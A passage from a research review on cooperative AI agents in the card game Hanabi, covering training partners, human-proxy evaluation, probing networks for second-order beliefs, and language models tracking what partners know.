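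Training with varied partners gives an agent more reason to pay attention to its partner. The fictitious co-play agent had a memory, so it could in principle use the early moves of a game to work out which of its 144 training partners a new partner most resembled. But all of those training partners had learned by self-play, and there was no guarantee that any of them used conventions resembling the H-Group's. Dizdarević and colleagues mention a later method, ADVERSITY, which tries to produce skilled training partners that follow sensible but different conventions.

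These artificial partners can be replaced with an imitation of real ones, cloned from records of human play. The clone is a composite of everyone in the data. If it has a memory, it may adjust its predictions as it sees more of a player's moves, since weak and strong players tend to act differently. The best-response agent had learned to suit a typical player in the records, and because it had no memory, it couldn't use earlier turns to work out how its current partner played.

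Designers can also give an agent human-style conventions directly, as in Piers's hand-written rules and the H-Group prompt for DeepSeek-R1. This helps if the partner uses the same conventions, and it makes the agent's behaviour easier to explain. But the conventions alone don't show whether a particular partner knows a convention or has just misapplied it. A language model could consider such questions while choosing a move, but the challenge measured only its scores.

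Apart from fictitious co-play, these methods mostly prepare an agent for one kind of partner. Fictitious co-play gives the agent an opportunity to distinguish between partners, but we can't tell from the agent's score whether it did so.

### Can proxies predict how people will play?

One reason for doubt is that the proxies represent a particular group of players. Fukushima and Puphal note that the hanab.live community publishes its convention system and teaches it to players. The board-game club members in the 2020 test weren't experts, and an agent that suits H-Group players might not have suited them.

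The proxies have also had little practice with partners who misunderstand them. A game lost on lives should count as zero, but the lowest score in the two-player records is 1, so the researchers seem to have left such games out. In the second stage of training, the proxies played only with copies of themselves. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that a proxy can still allow for a partner with different conventions, because its memory includes the partner's unexpected actions. But a record of those actions doesn't ensure that the proxy will respond to them as a person would. People can also carry what they learn about a partner into the next game, as Siu and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

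Other-Play beat self-play in both kinds of test, by 6.6 points with people and by 3.8 with the proxies. The agents and the scoring differed between the tests, so this only modestly supports using proxies. A more demanding check would be to pair the proxies with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent from the live studies. People scored about equally with those two agents, but SmartBot isn't in the published table, so it is unknown whether the proxies would too.

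Scores with proxies are even less informative about whether people will like an agent. In Siu and colleagues' study, the correlation between a game's score and the player's rating of how well the team had played was about 0.28, so the score accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in those ratings. Ratings of the agent's own play did not correlate significantly with the score. A best-response agent that seldom acts like a person could have the same problem as Other-Play, earning points with partners who find it hard to understand.

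## Does an agent's network represent what its partner believes?

A good score with human proxies shows that an agent has learned which actions work with such partners, but not whether its network keeps track of what they believe. Researchers can search the network's internal activity for an estimate of the partner's beliefs. They can also put the agent in situations where such an estimate would lead to one move and a learned habit would lead to another. Most of the relevant work on Hanabi concerns players' beliefs about their own cards.

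### Four things a network might hold

In the opening example, Ana sees that one of Ben's cards is a green 1, and she names green. Her network might then hold any of the following:

- Ben's actual cards, which she can see
- her belief about her own cards, which she can't see
- an estimate of Ben's belief about his cards, which on literal information gives the green card a 30% chance of being playable
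- a fixed rule that links a situation to a response, such as "if the partner holds a playable 1, name its rank"

Only the estimate of Ben's belief is a second-order belief, which SAD's auxiliary task doesn't train. The fixed rule could lead Ana to a good hint even if nothing in her network corresponded to the 30%.

To look for an estimate of Ben's belief, a researcher could train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from the activity inside a finished network. Ana knows that the card is playable, so a probe that returns 100% after the green hint may have found only what she sees. A probe for Ben's belief must return 30%. Comparing several positions at the start of a game separates the two quantities:

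| Ben's card | Ana's hint | Is the card playable? | Ben's literal probability that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green 1 | Green | Yes | 30% |
| Green 1 | 1 | Yes | 100% |
| Green 3 | Green | No | 30% |
| Green 3 | 3 | No | 0% |

Telling Ben that the card is green doesn't change his estimate that it is a 1, because 1s make up 30% of the green cards and 30% of the whole deck (15 of 50). A network that recorded only whether Ben had received a hint about the card would therefore not match the last column.

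These figures leave out the cards in Ana's hand, so a probe could at best recover an average of the estimates Ben might have.

### What probes have found

A probe might recover the 30% only because the network received a literal belief as an input. Even the plain recurrent networks of Foerster and colleagues received one. A belief that depends on a convention is a better target for a probe. In the blue code from the earlier example, a blue hint raises Ben's estimate for his newest card from 30% to 96%. If Ana trained with him, her network might represent the 96%, which isn't in the literal belief she receives.

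A researcher who can see both hands could obtain this target by running a belief network, like the one in learned belief search, on what Ben has observed. The researcher would then train the probe to predict that network's output from the activity in Ana's network. Repeating this with Ana's raw inputs, and with an untrained network of the same design, would show how much of the probe's success comes from what Ana's network learned. A failed probe would be less informative, because the network might store the belief in a form that the probe can't read.

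No published study seems to have probed a Hanabi network for second-order belief. The closest result comes from Yōkai, a cooperative game in which players group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one, and reveals or places a hint card. Players can see which cards their partner inspects, but not the colours. If Ben looks at two cards and moves one next to the other, Ana can infer that they are probably the same colour. If she already knows that one is blue, she can infer that the other is probably blue too.

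In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) tested agents trained with Other-Play, off-belief learning and IPPO with a strong reward for varied choices. All three methods achieve nearly perfect cross-play in Hanabi. In Yōkai, however, the agents scored lower in cross-play than in self-play, and their networks represented beliefs less well with unfamiliar partners. One would expect this if an agent's beliefs depend partly on its training partner's habits. Good cross-play in Hanabi therefore does not guarantee that a method produces beliefs that remain reliable with any partner.

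Sometimes a probe finds little even about hidden cards. *SkyNet* (2026) reports probes of agents that play another card game, using 44,179 decisions from 150 games. The probes' score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Probes of the ordinary agent scored no higher than zero on the total value of the opponent's hidden cards. Only one version with extra belief training scored above zero for both players' hidden cards, with 0.076 for the player's own and 0.168 for the opponent's. An agent can thus learn to play without storing much about hidden cards in a form that a simple probe can read.

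### Changing a belief inside the network

Information that a probe can read from an agent's network may have little effect on what the agent does. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a game in which an agent's partner heads for one of three corridors. At the start of an episode, a probe of the agent's network did no better than chance at predicting the partner's corridor. By the fifth step, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, had reached 0.90. Adding the probe's direction for a chosen corridor to the agent's memory during play slightly shifted the probabilities of its next actions but didn't change its longer-term behaviour.

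This may mean that the agent ignored its information about the partner. It may also mean that the direction that best predicts the corridor isn't the one the network uses, or that the change was too small.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) report a more successful intervention in *Beliefs in feedback*. They connected two simple simulated agents so that each one's output became the other's input, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the resulting sequence. Each agent had a hidden memory state. The researchers calculated what an ideal observer would believe about each agent's state, and simple probes recovered these beliefs from the transformer almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992.

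The beliefs about the two agents occupied separate parts of the network's activity, so Ehrlich and colleagues could replace one with a belief from a different sequence of events and leave the other alone. This moved the prediction about 98% of the way to the one that the new belief implied. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions. But steering the predictions was ineffective for some of the processes they tried. Their network was also an observer that estimated hidden states, not a player that estimated what another player believed.

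The same intervention in Hanabi would start with the green hint. If a probe located the 30% that represents Ben's belief in Ana's network, a researcher could raise it to 100% without changing her own view of Ben's cards. Ana should then stop giving hints about the green 1 and expect Ben to play it. If the intervention also changed which card Ana thought it was, the researcher would have altered more than her representation of Ben's belief. A fixed rule might produce the same hints in ordinary games, but it would have no single quantity that a researcher could change to shift all these decisions in the right way.

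### Situations that separate a belief from a habit

Some tests use only the agent's behaviour. Suppose no stack has begun and Ben holds one card of each rank, including the green 1. Ana has named 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each hint pointed to one of his other cards. Ben can work out that the remaining card is a 1, although no hint has pointed to it. If Ana tracks his belief, she can save the next hint token, but if she follows the rule "name the rank of any 1 that no hint has pointed to", she will waste it. Agents would rarely see this combination of hints in training, so they are unlikely to have learned a special response to it.

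Another test would hide a hint from Ben and tell Ana that he had missed it. If she has just named 1, his estimate for the green card is still 30%, so she should name 1 again. Masking some of an agent's own inputs would instead show which information that agent uses. The rules of Hanabi make every hint public, so agents have had no practice with missed hints and could fail the test for that reason, even if they can estimate beliefs in ordinary games. Yōkai suits this test better because what each player has seen differs from turn to turn.

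In Hanabi with three or more players, a partner can also have a false belief. In the finesse, for example, the third player is likely to misidentify the card that the first player points to. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses a simplified finesse to illustrate why higher-order knowledge of strategies matters, such as knowing what another player knows about one's own strategy.

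A successful finesse in self-play would be weak evidence that an agent knows what its partner believes, because the agent could have learned the pattern "name 2 when the next player holds the missing 1 and the player after that holds the 2" and the matching response. A better test would pair the agent with two kinds of second player, one that understands the finesse and one that doesn't. An agent with that knowledge should try the finesse only with the first kind, once it has had a chance to tell them apart.

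The two-player version of the test changes how the partner interprets hints. Ana should use the blue hint with a partner who shares her code and look for a more explicit hint with a partner who takes hints literally. Even if she does, she may only have learned one rule for each type of partner.

### Adapting to a partner without modelling beliefs

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately built an agent of that kind. They wanted it to reuse what it knew about a game when it met a new partner, without the heavy computation needed to model the partner's beliefs. Its network has one *task module* for the game and a separate *partner module* for each partner. To choose an action, the agent multiplies the probabilities from the two modules:

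P(action with partner *i*) ∝ task module(action) × partner module *i*(action)

Suppose two hints are equally good under the rules, so the task module gives each 50%. If the partner module gives the first 90% and the second 10%, the agent will choose the first hint 90% of the time. If the task module instead gives the first hint 98% because the second is clearly bad, and the partner module gives each 50%, the agent will choose the first hint 98% of the time.

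During training, a penalty keeps the task module's probabilities close to the agent's average behaviour across its partners. This average concentrates on one action when the agent should take that action with every partner, but stays spread across several actions when partners have different conventions. The partner modules account for those differences.

Shih and colleagues tested the method in a smaller version of Hanabi, with one colour and a maximum score of 5, and used only partners trained by self-play. They report that separating the modules helped the agent adapt to new partners. However, each new partner needs a new module and more training, and someone has to tell the agent which partner it has. The partner module contains a learned response to that partner, but nothing in it has to correspond to what the partner believes.

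People also carry conventions from one task to another. In a separate experiment by Shih and colleagues, 23 pairs of people tried to choose the same option without talking. After some practice, they faced new choices, two of which required them to settle on one of two equally good options. Pairs coordinated better on the first try when the same two options had also been the best in practice. They could do this by repeating what had worked, without reasoning about each other's beliefs.

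### Belief models that work with unfamiliar partners

Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, trained separate networks to infer a player's hidden cards from the history of a game, including the partner's actions. They used games played by thirteen SAD agents and twelve Other-Play agents. The SAD agents averaged only 6.26 points in cross-play.

The researchers trained some belief models on one agent's games and others on the games of six or twelve agents in the same group. They then tested the models on games by agents the models hadn't encountered. The models trained on several agents were almost as accurate as a model trained on the test agent itself. These models may have learned to recognise from a partner's earlier actions what sort of conventions it was using.

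Muglich and colleagues also compared predictions of a card's exact identity with predictions of whether it was playable, discardable or neither. For SAD agents, a model predicted better when the test agent could play well with one of the training agents, and this link was clearer when the model predicted whether a card was playable or discardable. The researchers take this as a sign that SAD agents use conventions to tell a partner what to do with a card rather than its exact identity. Other-Play agents' conventions seemed to convey more about exact identity.

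To see whether the belief model improved play, they trained agents to respond to six partners and tested them with others from the same group. Some of these agents also received the belief model's internal activity as an input:

| Agent | Unfamiliar SAD partners | Unfamiliar Other-Play partners |
|---|---|---|
| Without the belief model | 10.29 | 17.49 |
| With the belief model | 12.36 | 18.30 |

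The standard errors are about 0.8 to 1.1 points, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. The gain was highly statistically significant with SAD partners but borderline with Other-Play partners. A belief model trained only on SAD games also raised the score with Other-Play partners, to 18.11, so some of what it had learned applied beyond the SAD agents it was trained on.

These results show that a network can learn to interpret signals from a partner whose policy it doesn't know in advance. But the model predicts the cards that the observing player can't see, so if Ana uses it, it estimates her hand, not what Ben thinks about his. Muglich and colleagues suggest that training an agent with the model's activity might encourage it to form beliefs about beliefs, but they did not test this.

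Muglich and colleagues' analysis of the belief model also fits a simpler kind of inference. Of the model's inputs, the learned representations varied most for which cards a hint had pointed to, the last action and the number of cards left in the deck. They treat this variation as a sign of an input's importance, but it is only indirect evidence. A convention can depend largely on such surface features, as when a hint about one card tells the partner to play another.

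Designers can also build nested beliefs into an agent. One version of deep reinforcement learning for Hanabi calculates the probabilities of possible hands, reasons to a limited depth about what players believe about each other, and gives agents an extra reward for sharing useful private knowledge. Its designers tested it against Rainbow and found it useful. This is evidence that second-order reasoning helps agents learn, but it doesn't show that SAD or off-belief agents develop such reasoning when it isn't built in.

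### Language models that write down their deductions

Language models can describe a partner's knowledge in words, which makes the models' apparent beliefs easier to examine. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) has players explain how they expect a partner to interpret a hint, and has the partner explain why the hint was given. *LLM-Coordination* (2023) uses multiple-choice questions. In one, no stack has been started, the partner holds a white 1, and the model must choose a hint that will lead the partner to play a card. A model could make the obvious choice, naming 1, by following the rule "name 1s at the start". The question would test belief tracking better if the partner already knew which card was a 1.

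Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had 17 language models play complete games in teams of two to five copies. Each model played ten games per team size, under partial scoring. The researchers used three kinds of prompt:

- **Watson** gives the model the state of the game and the colours or ranks that players have learned directly from hints.
- **Sherlock** adds a list of every colour and rank each card could still have, which the game software works out from the hints. It also includes strategic advice and tells the model to calculate probabilities.
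- **Mycroft** leaves most of this work to the model, which has to write down what it thinks each player knows. It receives its own notes again on its next turn.

The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Models trained to reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, and the others below 10. Sherlock usually raised the reasoning models' scores, by an average of 2.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini but only 0.6 for o4-mini. It lowered the scores of all the non-reasoning models except Mistral Medium 3.

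These effects don't show how much the lists of possible cards helped, because Sherlock also changes the instructions. A smaller experiment removed only the lists from an existing prompt. Grok-3-mini played the same five-player deck ten times with each version, averaging 14.5 points with the lists and 15.4 without them. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the model had not used the deductions effectively. A difference of 0.9 points over ten games could easily be chance, but the result gives no sign that the model was using the lists to guide its play.

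Information about what partners already know seems to affect which hints models give. Without it in the Watson prompt, the models repeated facts their partners had already been told. This resembles the test of changing a belief and watching the agent's behaviour, except that the belief is in the prompt. It suggests that models can use a description of a partner's knowledge, but have trouble working out what the partner knows without a record of earlier turns.

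Mycroft supplies such a record, but the models have to keep it accurate themselves. Average scores were lower than with Sherlock by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ramesh and colleagues found that even the strongest of these models made mistakes tracking the game. The lower scores can't all be due to mistakes about partners' beliefs, because the models also had to track their own cards and how cards shift position after a play or discard.

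Some of these mistakes are easy to identify from the notes. Everyone can work out what a player can deduce from the content of the hints, so everyone's notes about it should agree. If Ana writes that Ben has ruled out red for a card and Cara writes that he hasn't, at least one of them is wrong. This kind of error can't be detected from a score, which may improve without the notes becoming more accurate. When the researchers trained a small model on ratings of possible moves, its Mycroft score rose by 6.6 points, although the training did not explicitly reward accurate tracking.

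Mixed teams of language models didn't fail as badly as mixed teams of SAD agents. Under Mycroft, teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams with one Grok-3-mini player scored between the two. Ramesh and colleagues call this preliminary because they tested only one pair of models. Language models learn from much of the same human writing, so they may share enough habits to cooperate without tracking one another's beliefs.

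Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores don't show what current models can do. In Hayler and colleagues' more recent study, players often attributed the wrong policy to a partner by assuming it followed the good touch principle.

Ramesh and colleagues' main experiments compare whole prompts, so they can't show whether a model acts on a particular note. Mycroft would allow a more direct test. Suppose Ana's notes correctly record that Ben knows only that his card is green. A researcher could change them to say that he knows it is a green 1, and leave everything else the same. If Ana uses her notes, she should stop giving hints about that card. If she still tells him it is a 1, she is choosing her hints in some other way.

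*TriEx* (2026) reports a test of this kind in poker. Language models kept notes on their opponents' tendencies, such as how aggressively they bet, and the models' decisions changed when the researchers edited the notes. An opponent's aggressiveness is a general trait, though, and a model can react to it without representing what the opponent believes about any card.
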